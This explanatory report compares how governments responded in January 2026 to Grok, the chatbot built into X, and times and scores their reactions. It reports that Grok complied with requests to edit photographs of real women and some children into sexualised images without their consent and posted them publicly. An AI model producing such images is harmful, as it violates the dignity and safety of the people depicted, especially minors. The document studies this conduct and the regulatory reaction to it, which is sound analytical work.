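# Why countries respond differently to the same AI incident

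## What counts as the same incident, and what counts as a response?

AI products reach users in dozens of countries on the same day, but each country has its own power to investigate, fine or block them. In the European Union, EU institutions hold part of that power. Authorities can therefore react very differently to the same failure of the same product.

In January 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI has built into the social network X, had it edit photographs to undress women and some children, and Grok posted the results publicly. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, announced a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) had found no official response by 16 January from any federal regulator in the United States,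 xAI's home country. Explaining these differences requires first deciding what the common event was and which official statements and actions to compare.

### What makes an event an AI incident

Many definitions of an AI incident build on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights and the laws that protect them, or to property, communities or the environment. The paper uses the term "AI hazard" when harm is plausible but has not happened.

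Legislators have written narrower definitions. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared several laws in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that none defines "incident" on its own. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include a death or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers four situations, including loss of control over an advanced model and harm from a catastrophic risk. A flood of sexualised images could meet the European definition but is unlikely to meet the Californian one.

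Comparing governments requires a broader definition than any of these, because officials often act before anyone has shown harm. But they cannot act on a failure that nobody outside the company knows about. Here, an AI incident is a publicly known event in which an AI system causes harm or comes to look like a serious risk.

Counting only public incidents probably leaves some failures out. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators brought 456 of them to light, and the companies' own monitoring only 24. Companies presumably catch and fix other failures quietly, and governments never learn of those.

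### When two countries face the same incident

The catalogues count the Grok affair differently. The AI Incident Database has one entry, number 1329, which includes both The Guardian's *Elon Musk's Grok AI generates images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) and WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women* (2026), about attacks on women in hijabs and saris. The OECD's monitor has at least seven entries. One, *Grok AI Generates Harmful Sexualized Deepfake Images, Triggers International Investigations* (2026), consists of Indonesian- and Malay-language articles, some about Indonesian celebrities who had complained. Another, *Grok AI Blocked and Restricted After Generating Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*, is mostly about what governments did, so the reaction has its own incident entry.

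*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how the monitor takes clusters of articles from a news platform and uses a language model to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Articles about the same event can easily end up in different clusters if they are in different languages or from different weeks.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merges three databases into 9,001 incidents. It counts a harmful event or a continuous episode once, and treats the investigations, lawsuits and fines that follow as part of it. The same harm from a different company's product counts as a separate incident. In doubtful cases the paper keeps records apart, on the grounds that a wrong merger erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. When comparing governments, a missed merger is the worse error, because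 it hides that two countries were reacting to the same incident.

Two countries face the same incident when the same product does the same kind of harm, or raises the same fear, in both during the same period, even if one country suffers more. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at more than three million in under two weeks, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. That figure is worldwide, so it doesn't show how many victims were Indonesian or British. The victims also differed by country. In Sweden they included the deputy prime minister, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*. Some governments may have acted faster simply because the scandal affected their own people more directly.

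The starting date is also a choice. Sidhu and colleagues count deciding when an incident begins and ends among the field's unsolved problems, and the Grok case illustrates the difficulty. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* (2026) repeated a request for an investigation that fifteen groups had made the previous August. Every government was slow if the count starts in August, but Indonesia took about a week to respond if it starts in the first days of January, when the international press took up the story. January is the better starting point for comparing speed, because by then officials everywhere could hardly have missed the problem.

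### Scandals, findings and arrivals

In the Grok scandal, users and journalists exposed visible harm, and governments in many countries had to decide at about the same time what to do. The best-known action against ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, began with a regulator. In 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered a stop to the service. Its notice, cited in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), gave as reasons the unlawful collection of personal data and the lack of any age check for children. Few members of the public had noticed a harm. One regulator's finding brought the matter to other governments' attention, so the triggering event was already a response, and what other countries did afterwards may have been a reaction to Italy as much as to ChatGPT.

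DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot spread around the world in January 2025, is a third kind of case. Governments worried chiefly about what might happen to users' data under Chinese law. Under Perset and Aranda's scheme, this risk would mostly be a hazard, whereas unlawful data collection can count as an incident because it breaches laws that protect rights. The product's origin was also part of the alarm from the beginning, so it is hard to separate what the product did from where it came from.

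Some bans are not responses to any incident, because the government routinely blocks most foreign services. *Trustworthiness of Legal Considerations for the Use of LLMs in Education* (2025) discusses Italy's 31-day ban on ChatGPT alongside the continuing bans in North Korea and Syria, which it attributes to long-standing control of the internet.

### From a statement to a block

In a comparison of governments, a "response" is what a public body does about the company or its product. Some of the literature uses the word differently. AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* reserves it for the public reply of the company or person allegedly responsible. Government responses differ in stringency, meaning how far they restrict the company or the product. The table arranges them roughly from mild to severe, with examples reported by Hendrix and Jahangir, Jahangir, Ofcom and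 The Standard.

| Step | Effect on the company | Example from the Grok case |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | None in law | Swedish leaders condemn the images |
| Letter or demand for information | Has to explain itself, usually by a deadline | Ofcom contacts X on 5 January and wants answers by 9 January |
| Order to preserve evidence | Has to keep documents for a possible case | The European Commission orders X on 8 January to keep its Grok files until the end of 2026 |
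| Investigation | Faces a case that can end in penalties | Canada's privacy commissioner extends a case against X to xAI on 15 January |
| Warning with a deadline | Has to change the product or face proceedings | Three Brazilian bodies give xAI 30 days |
| Lawsuit, binding order or fine | Has to defend itself, change the product or pay | Malaysia announces legal action on 13 January |
| Nationwide block | Loses access to users in the country | Indonesia blocks Grok on 10 January |

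A severe response can cost a company less than a milder one. Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January but restored access within two weeks, while Ofcom's slower procedure can end in a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Blocks can also be incomplete. *Grok blocked* (2026), from the Indonesia newsletter Nusantara Notes, reports that its writer could still open Grok inside X two days after the ministry blocked it.

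Measuring how quickly a country responds takes three dates. The first action is the first documented step that a public body aims at the company, such as a letter. A formal action is one with legal effect, meaning an opened investigation, a binding order, a block, a fine or a lawsuit. The final decision is the ruling, settlement or closure that ends the case. Ofcom took its first action on 5 January and its formal action on 12 January. It can make a final decision only after gathering evidence, issuing a provisional decision and hearing the company's reply. Indonesia acted in a different order, imposing a block before holding formal talks with X about conditions for lifting it.

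These dates depend on what counts as a response. The European Commission's order of 8 January legally required X to keep documents, so it counts as a formal action, although a spokesperson stressed that it did not signal a new formal investigation. The Commission opened one on 26 January. If only investigations count, the EU responded eighteen days later.

Several actions in January 2026 looked like responses but fall outside the definition. A Brazilian member of parliament demanded that the authorities suspend X, and three American senators wrote to Apple and Google, but individual legislators are not public bodies. Malaysia's regulator at first announced investigations, but they targeted X's users rather than the company.

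A claim that a country did nothing also has to specify a period and a level of government. The US Justice Department told reporters in general terms that it would prosecute makers of child abuse material, apparently without naming Grok or xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026) records that California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. No federal regulator acted in the first two weeks, but it would be wrong to say that the United States did nothing. The date matters because X announced, also on 14 January, that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. A government that had waited until then was considering a product that the company said it had changed.

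### Who acts

Ministries are part of the government of the day, and a minister can often act overnight. Indonesia's block came from its Ministry of Communication and Digital, and India's information technology ministry demanded a report from X on how it would comply with Indian law. Communications and online safety regulators, such as Ofcom and Australia's eSafety Commissioner, supervise broadcasters, networks or platforms, usually at some distance from ministers. But a body's type is a poor guide to its powers. Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Commission is also a regulator of this kind, and it restricted access to Grok on its own authority, which Ofcom cannot do without a court order.

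Data protection authorities are independent bodies that enforce privacy law, such as the Italian authority that stopped ChatGPT. Prosecutors look for crimes by people or companies and can use criminal investigation powers. For example, French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February (Branch, 2026, *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest platforms, which is why Ireland's media regulator said it was working through the Commission.

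Each regulator investigates a different question about the same images. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk to British users before it changed its service, while Canada's privacy commissioner is examining whether the companies had valid consent to use people's data. A country can have several such cases open at once. Its response time is then that of its fastest regulator, so a comparison between countries has to record which regulator that was.

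### Focusing events

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to sudden, fairly rare events that harm or threaten a definable place or community and become known to officials and the public almost simultaneously. The Grok incident fits this definition only in part, because warnings had accumulated for months and the victims lived in many countries. The theory explains why a problem gets attention better than it explains what governments then do. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect they will have. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of school shootings, which get onto the agenda but seldom change policy. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity,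 and Time* (Birkland, 2019) adds that events do not create new policies by themselves, and that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident led different countries to different conclusions. The theory transfers only partly to AI incidents, because much of the research concerns new legislation in the United States, whereas early reactions to an AI incident mostly apply existing laws. Three conditions named in *During Disaster* plausibly matter in both settings: the character of the agencies, the law already in force and the experience of nearby jurisdictions.

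### The candidate explanations

Legal powers are the easiest explanation to check. Indonesia's ministry relied on a 2020 regulation on private operators of electronic systems, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*, while in Britain only a court can order internet providers to block a site. If legal powers explain the differences, blocks should come soonest where one official can order them. In *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement*, Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026) give national law a large role but also attribute many of the differences to national political concerns.

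Law leaves regulators discretion over priorities, risks and timing. Italy's privacy authority stopped ChatGPT under a regulation that applied throughout the EU, but its counterparts in other member states did not.

A company's home state may protect it, and other governments may fear that state's displeasure or distrust its products. After Britain opened its investigation, the US State Department warned that "nothing is off the table", according to an article in Lawfare. Branch, an advocate at the consumer group Public Citizen, blames Washington's passivity on political influence and dependence on private suppliers, and notes that federal agencies were adopting Grok. This argument does not distinguish between protecting all domestic companies and protecting only a well-connected one.

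Domestic politics and economic stakes cover public anger, the standing of the victims, elections, and what a country hopes to gain from the company as an investor, employer or supplier. These pressures can divide a cabinet. Ireland's communications minister, for example, broke with government colleagues by holding users responsible rather than X.

The remaining possibility is that one country copied another. The German broadcaster DW reported that Indonesia blocked Grok on a Saturday and Malaysia blocked it the next day. The one-day gap suggests imitation, but both governments had been reading the same news for a week and may have acted independently.

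## What did governments do about Grok's sexualised images?

Someone making a fake sexual image of a real person used to have to find a suitable tool, get hold of a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere. As Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Grok's image editing on X combined these steps into one. A user replied to a photograph on X and told Grok what to change, and Grok posted the edited picture publicly in the same thread.

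The people in the photographs usually had no part in the request. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week around New Year. About 95 per cent were replies, and almost all of those came from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. In some threads, a teenager had posted a picture of herself and asked for a harmless edit, such as being shown as a ballerina. Other users then asked for sexualised versions, and Grok complied. Only 6 per cent of the images showed public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

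### How many images Grok made

An update in December had made it easier to ask Grok to edit images. The surge began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold increase.

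Four studies estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual. They used different samples and different definitions.

| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues, for The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluids | 65 per cent, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
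| Bouchaud | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis | 53 per cent, with no overall total |
| Fontana and colleagues | About 50,000 conversations with a Grok image, from 19 February to 27 March | Sexualised images of real people without their consent | About 3 per cent |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The campaign group's figure is higher at least partly because the group also counted images of men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group found 12,995 sexual images in its sample of 20,000 and scaled this up to an estimate of 3,002,712. The last few digits of that estimate are meaningless, but the sample is large enough that the share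 of sexual images is fairly reliable if the images were classified correctly.

The figure for children is much less certain. The group's total of about 23,000 is extrapolated from only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. Bouchaud's model classified 2 per cent of images as showing people who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, a much smaller share than the campaign group found.

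None of the three January studies measured consent. If a woman asked Grok to edit her own photograph to show her in a swimsuit, all three would count the result as a sexualised image. Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring consent, because they looked at what the user had asked for and compared the original picture with the result. Their 3 per cent can't be compared directly with the January figures, because they used a narrower definition and X had restricted the feature by then.

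The two large estimates appeared on 22 January, after most of the governments that acted that month had done so. Those governments relied on press reports, complaints from the public and, from 6 January, Bouchaud's sample. They knew the problem was widespread, but did not yet know that it involved millions of images.

### From the first reports to the first blocks

The international press took up the story on Friday 2 January, and two governments acted the same day. French ministers reported the images to the public prosecutor and to Pharos, the state's service for reporting illegal online content. They also asked the media regulator, Arcom, to examine whether X had broken the Digital Services Act (Digital Policy Alert, *Government announced investigation into X over Grok-generated sexist and sexual content*, 2026). Paris prosecutors widened an existing criminal investigation into X to cover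 the images, according to *France: Prosecutors widen criminal investigation into X* (Durand, Herrero and Marzolf, 2026).

That Friday, India's information technology ministry sent X a notice telling it to remove the unlawful images, suspend offending accounts, review how Grok handled prompts and pictures, and report back within 72 hours, according to LiveLaw.

Malaysia followed on 3 January. Its communications regulator was investigating both X's users and harm on the platform itself, and would summon X's representatives, according to Bernama's *MCMC Probes Online Harm On X, Platform Representatives To Be Summoned* (2026). The same day, the regulator sent X and xAI a notice demanding better safeguards.

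Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January. A European Commission spokesperson called the images illegal and "appalling", and Fortune (2026) reported on 6 January that Britain's technology minister had demanded urgent action from X. Germany's media minister accused Grok of breaking the Digital Services Act, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Arab News' *Indonesia threatens to ban Musk's Grok AI over degrading images* (2026) reports that Indonesia's communications ministry announced the first findings of an investigation on 7 January and threatened to block both Grok and X.

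X then made its first concession, limiting image generation by Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date this to Thursday 8 January, as does a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Other accounts give 9 January, probably because it was already Friday in Europe and Asia. The number of images fell sharply, but free users could still edit pictures through a separate button on X and through Grok's own app and website. France's AI envoy, Chappaz, dismissed the change as a scam, according to *'It's a scam'* (2026).

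Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, both after the first concession, which they apparently found insufficient. Malaysia's regulator had sent X notices on 3 and 8 January, and X had replied on 7 and 9 January, according to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026). Indonesia blocked Grok three days after threatening to do so.

India had also found X's first reply unsatisfactory, as Hendrix and Jahangir noted on 8 January, but it kept negotiating. Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* quotes government sources as saying that X had admitted its mistake, blocked around 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. These sources were unnamed and had an interest in showing that the government's notice had worked.

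### The second concession and what followed

On 13 January Indonesian officials met X in Jakarta. The company promised to act against offending accounts and said Grok would not produce pornographic content, according to the Indonesian National Police's *X Commits to Prevent Grok AI From Generating Pornographic Content* (2026). A day later X announced its second concession, the limit on editing pictures of real people, which applied to all users.

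This change was also incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikini images but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private. Fontana and colleagues, whose data start five weeks after the announcement, found non-consensual sexual images throughout the period they studied.

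Officials did not close the cases they had already opened. Ofcom called X's measures "a welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation. California took new steps on the day X announced the measures, and Canada did so the day after.

The Philippines went further and blocked Grok after the second concession. Renato Paraiso, the head of the country's cybercrime centre, told AFP that the government could not "make decisions based on announcements", according to Space War (2026). The block covered Grok's website, but Grok still worked inside X. Paraiso admitted to The Edge Singapore that the government could only block websites. The authorities lifted the restriction on 21 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Information and Communications Technology lifted access restriction* (2026).

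Japan's Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and gave it a written request for improvements. The minister Kimi Onoda made this public only on 16 January, and X had not replied by then. On 23 January, 35 American state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes.

The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January. The case went beyond the images, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also widened a December 2023 investigation into the systems that choose which posts X's users see, because X planned to base them on Grok, as Chan reported in *EU investigates Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Indonesia's block was still in force on 27 January, while the ministry waited for X to confirm that it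 had met the government's conditions, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026).

### First and formal actions by jurisdiction

The table lists each jurisdiction's first action and first formal action in January 2026. Speeches and condemnations do not count.

| Jurisdiction | First action | Formal action | Main source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
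| France | 2 January: ministers refer X to prosecutors and Arcom | 2 January: prosecutors widen a criminal investigation | Digital Policy Alert, Durand and colleagues |
| India | 2 January: notice to X | 2 January: the same notice, which contains orders | News On AIR, LiveLaw |
| Malaysia | 3 January: notice to X and xAI | 11 January: block | The Star |
| United Kingdom | 5 January: Ofcom demands an explanation | 12 January: Ofcom opens an investigation | Ofcom |
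| Indonesia | 7 January: ministry reports first findings and threatens a block | 10 January: block | Arab News, RRI |
| European Commission | 8 January: order to keep documents | 8 January: the same order; 26 January: investigation | Hendrix and Jahangir, European Commission |
| Japan | 9 January: written request to X's subsidiary | None known | Minister's disclosure of 16 January |
| United States, states | 14 January: California | 14 January: California's attorney general opens an investigation | Hendrix and Jahangir |
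| Canada | 15 January: privacy commissioner adds xAI to a case against X | 15 January: the same step | Hendrix and Jahangir |
| Philippines | 16 January: order to block | 16 January: the same order | SunStar, Digital Policy Alert |
| Australia | Early January: online safety regulator looks into reported images | None clearly aimed at the company by 16 January | Hendrix and Jahangir |
| Brazil | Second half of January: three public bodies give xAI 30 days | None known | Hendrix and Jahangir, for the period to 16 January |
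| Ireland | None separate from the Commission's | None by a regulator; privacy inquiry opened on 16 February | SCL, Chan |
| United States, federal | None by 16 January | None by 16 January | Hendrix and Jahangir |

Several of these dates differ from those in the trackers and press summaries. Hendrix and Jahangir, relying on a newspaper, put India's notice on 3 January, but *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR, reported it on the evening of 2 January. In the Philippines, officials announced the block on 15 January, but the ministry asked the telecommunications regulator to carry it out on 16 January, according to SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026). *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026), from the state radio RRI, cites the minister's press release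 of 10 January for Indonesia's block. Conger and colleagues list the United States among the governments that had started investigations, presumably referring to California, since no federal inquiry was on record.

For some countries, the date of formal action depends on what counts as formal. India's notice cited the ministry's statutory powers and told X what to do, so the table lists it as a binding order. Malaysia's first notice also made demands, but X held no Malaysian licence, so it is less clear that the notice bound the company. Counting it would put Malaysia's formal action eight days earlier, on 3 January instead of 11 January. Indonesia's preliminary investigation is also hard to classify, but counting it would change the date by only three days.

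Ireland's media regulator had no case of its own because it was helping the European Commission prepare one, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. Irish police were looking into about 200 reports of Grok images by mid-January. The Irish privacy regulator notified X of its inquiry only on 16 February, according to Chan (2026), in *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*. By then, Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked Grok and restored it.

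Most of the governments that acted took their first action within two weeks of one another. France and India, which never blocked Grok, acted before the first two countries to block it.

### Governments that considered a block

Canada came closest to rejecting a block outright. The Telegraph, a British newspaper, had reported on the weekend of 10 January that Canada, Australia and Britain were considering joint action. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded that the country was not considering a ban on X, the social network. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked only the Grok chatbot, though Indonesia had also threatened to block X. Solomon's denial leaves open whether Canada ever considered blocking only the chatbot.

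Britain did not impose a block but kept the option open. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said on 9 January that all options were on the table. Ofcom would have to ask a court for a blocking order, and it reserves such requests for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. It called these orders "a significant regulatory intervention" because they cut people in Britain off from services and information.

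The French official Chappaz declined to say whether France would follow Malaysia and Indonesia, but indicated that the government was working on an international response. An official in Brussels said there would be no interim measures (temporary orders to X before the end of the case), according to *EU launches formal investigation of xAI over Grok's sexualized deepfakes*. Brazil had the most explicit domestic calls for a suspension, from a consumer institute and the member of parliament Erika Hilton, but its authorities chose to issue a warning with a deadline instead.

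### The reasons officials gave

Officials who blocked Grok justified it mainly by the need to prevent further harm. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, and said the block would protect women, children and the wider public. Her ministry had already given a more technical reason. It had initially found that Grok lacked adequate rules to stop people from making pornography out of photographs of Indonesians, according to ANTARA (2026), Indonesia's state news agency.

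Malaysia's regulator based its decision on X's replies. It said the company had relied mainly on users to report bad images and had not dealt with the risks in the tool's design. It called the block preventive and proportionate and promised to lift it once X had effective safeguards. The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026) reports that two days later the regulator announced legal action over the companies' failure to keep Malaysian users safe. Paraiso said the Philippine government also wanted the product changed, so that Grok could no longer generate pornography, especially of children.

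The bodies that opened investigations spoke more about the company's duties and procedure. Ofcom said it would treat the case as a matter of the highest priority, but that its investigation also had to be "legally robust and fairly decided". It added that its job was to judge X's precautions, not to tell platforms which posts to remove. The Commission said the risks of adding Grok to X seemed to have materialised, and that it would examine whether X had assessed them beforehand, as the law requires. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, called the use of people's data to make intimate deepfakes a growing threat to privacy.

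Officials also disagreed about who was to blame. India's ministry described users who set up fake accounts to post degrading images of women, but it held X responsible for failing to follow Indian rules and warned that compliance was mandatory. In France, Chappaz urged victims to go to court, pointing out that making such images can bring up to three years in prison. Solomon presented a bill to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes as part of Canada's response, which would also put responsibility on the people who spread them.

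Australia's online safety regulator had received reports about Grok images since late 2025. It said it had not gone further because the material it had reviewed as possible child exploitation did not meet the legal threshold, and it was still assessing the more recent reports about adults.

In the United States, federal and California officials described the problem differently. The Justice Department spoke of prosecuting individual offenders. Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the 2025 Take It Down Act against non-consensual intimate images, said the pictures clearly violated that law but that he was encouraged that X was taking them seriously. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, blamed xAI. He called its decision to create and host "a breeding ground for predators" vile and asked the state's attorney general to hold the company accountable.

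## How can responses be compared, and what can one incident prove?

Whether Indonesia reacted to the Grok images faster than the European Commission depends on which event starts the count, which official step ends it, and how a letter compares with a block. Different choices produce different rankings from the same facts. Even a ranking that everyone accepted would not show why the responses differed, because the countries differ in many ways at once.

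### Starting the clock

The simplest choice is to use one starting date for all countries. If day 0 is Friday 2 January 2026, when the international press took up the story, Ofcom sent its first letter on day 3 and opened its investigation on day 10. Indonesia blocked Grok on day 8 and Malaysia on day 9, and the Philippines announced its block on day 13. The Commission opened its formal case on day 24.

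Moving this common start changes the ratio between countries' response times, but not their order or the number of days between them. Counting from 2 January, the Commission took three times as long as Indonesia, which responded 16 days earlier. Counting from the middle of August 2025, the month American consumer groups first asked for an investigation, the Commission took about 164 days and Indonesia about 148, a difference of about a tenth.

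Giving each country its own starting date can also change how countries rank by speed. Australia's online safety regulator had been receiving reports since late 2025, so its own starting date would be earlier and make it look slower. National starting dates seem fairer, because a government can't react to a story that hasn't reached it. But a minister's statement often turns a foreign story into national news, and in that case the reaction itself sets the date from which researchers measure it.

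Small gaps in response time mean little, however the days are counted. Ofcom sent its letter on day 3, the first working day after the story broke. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over a weekend, so in working days both blocks fall between day 5 and day 6, and Ofcom's investigation falls on day 6.

Sources differ by a day on the dates of several actions, including the Philippine block, so a one-day difference between two countries is best treated as a tie.

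### Choosing which step to count

The choice of step matters more than the choice of date. The table ranks five of the authorities by four possible measures.

| Step counted | Order, with days since 2 January |
|---|---|
| First action | Malaysia 1, Britain 3, Indonesia 5, Commission 6, Philippines 13 |
| Formal action | Commission 6, Indonesia 8, Malaysia 9, Britain 10, Philippines 13 |
| Formal action, ignoring orders to keep documents | Indonesia 8, Malaysia 9, Britain 10, Philippines 13, Commission 24 |
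| Nationwide block | Indonesia 8, Malaysia 9, Philippines 13; none by Britain or the Commission |

The Commission ranks fourth, first or last, depending on the row. Malaysia would also rank first in the second and third rows if its notice of 3 January counted as a binding order.

Each of these rankings is valid for a different question. The date of a first action shows how soon officials noticed the problem and approached the company. The date of a block depends much more on who has the power to order one. A study of blocking power should therefore count blocks, and a study of public pressure might do better with first actions.

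Existing datasets already contain such choices. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Information and Communications Technology investigation into xAI over Grok* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, records the Philippine block as an interim ruling within an investigation that opened on 16 January and closed on 21 January. According to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), the government lifted the block after the developer promised to remove the image tools. Ofcom, by contrast, has to reach a reasoned decision. Anyone who used the database's labels to compare the length of investigations would still count the Philippine one as finished in five days.

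Comparisons of response times also depend on whether the EU counts once or as 27 countries. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission investigation into X's compliance with obligations under Digital Services Act* (2026) lists all 27 member states as implementers of the Commission's case. Six national governments outside the EU took formal action in January: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Britain, Canada and the Philippines. If the EU counts once, with its investigation on day 24, the median date for these seven is day 10. If it counts as 27 countries, the median is day 24, even though the dates of the actions are the same.

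Some actions are hard to attribute to the incident. Spain's government ordered prosecutors to examine X, Meta and TikTok over alleged AI-generated child abuse material. The Grok scandal probably contributed to that order, but Meta and TikTok had nothing to do with Grok.

### Scoring stringency

Responses can be numbered from mild to severe, for example 1 for a letter, 2 for an order to keep documents, 3 for an investigation, 4 for a warning with a deadline, 5 for a lawsuit, binding order or fine, and 6 for a nationwide block. The numbers show only the order of severity. A block is not necessarily twice as severe as an investigation, so an average of these scores has no clear meaning.

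A single score per country also doesn't show how long a measure lasted. Over the thirty days from 2 January, the Philippines peaked at 6 and Britain at 3, but Britain had the higher total when each day's score is added up. The Philippines' five-day block comes to 30 points. Ofcom spent seven days waiting for answers and assessing them, at 1 point a day, then 20 days investigating, at 3 points a day, which comes to 67. The peak shows how far a government was willing to go, while the total better reflects how long the company was under pressure.

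Both versions score measures as written. Campaign Asia's *Philippines follows Indonesia, Malaysia to ban Grok over AI deepfakes* reports that users in all three blocking countries could still reach Grok through virtual private networks and other workarounds. Grok's account on X was still answering Malaysian users days after the block. A score of 6 therefore overstates how much access people lost.

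The same step can also mean more in one country than in another. Ofcom had fined an AI "nudification" site over its age checks and had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms in less than a year, so an investigation is a fairly ordinary step for it.

Missing evidence needs its own code in a dataset. Mumtaz and colleagues, who checked incidents against several sets of rules, kept "insufficient evidence" separate from "non-compliant". For 92 per cent of the 219 incidents to which EU privacy law applied, public documents were not enough to determine compliance. Similarly, "no action found" does not establish that a government did nothing. Japan gave X's subsidiary a written request on 9 January but made it public only a week later, so a dataset that closed on 15 January would have wrongly recorded no action by Japan.

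### Countries that have not acted yet

Eight of the eleven jurisdictions in Hendrix and Jahangir's tracker had taken formal action by mid-February, not counting orders to keep documents. The eight took about 14 days on average, but that figure is misleadingly short because it leaves out the three that had not acted. Assigning those three an arbitrary long delay would be no better.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can account for countries that had not acted when their records ended. It follows each country from day 0 until it acts or its record ends. If the record ends first, statisticians call the country "censored". The calculation counts a censored country as not having acted up to that date and leaves it out afterwards.

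The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, estimates the share of countries that have not yet acted and plots it as a curve. The curve starts at 1. On each day when a country acts, the method multiplies its value by the share of the remaining countries that did not act that day.

The table applies this to the eleven jurisdictions. It does not count Australia's review of reported images or Brazil's 30-day warning as formal action. The record for both countries ends on day 46 (17 February), when Cyprus Mail published its list of reactions. The record for the US federal government ends on day 14 (16 January), when the tracker stopped.

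| Day | What happened | Jurisdictions remaining | Multiply by | Share not yet acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | France and India act | 11 | 9/11 | 0.82 |
| 8 | Indonesia acts | 9 | 8/9 | 0.73 |
| 9 | Malaysia acts | 8 | 7/8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | Britain acts | 7 | 6/7 | 0.55 |
| 13 | Canada acts | 6 | 5/6 | 0.45 |
| 14 | US federal record ends | 5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 24 | Commission opens its case | 4 | 3/4 | 0.34 |
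| 45 | Ireland's privacy regulator acts | 3 | 2/3 | 0.23 |

The curve passes one half on day 13, which is the median time to formal action. If the Commission's order to keep documents counts as formal action, the median falls to day 10.

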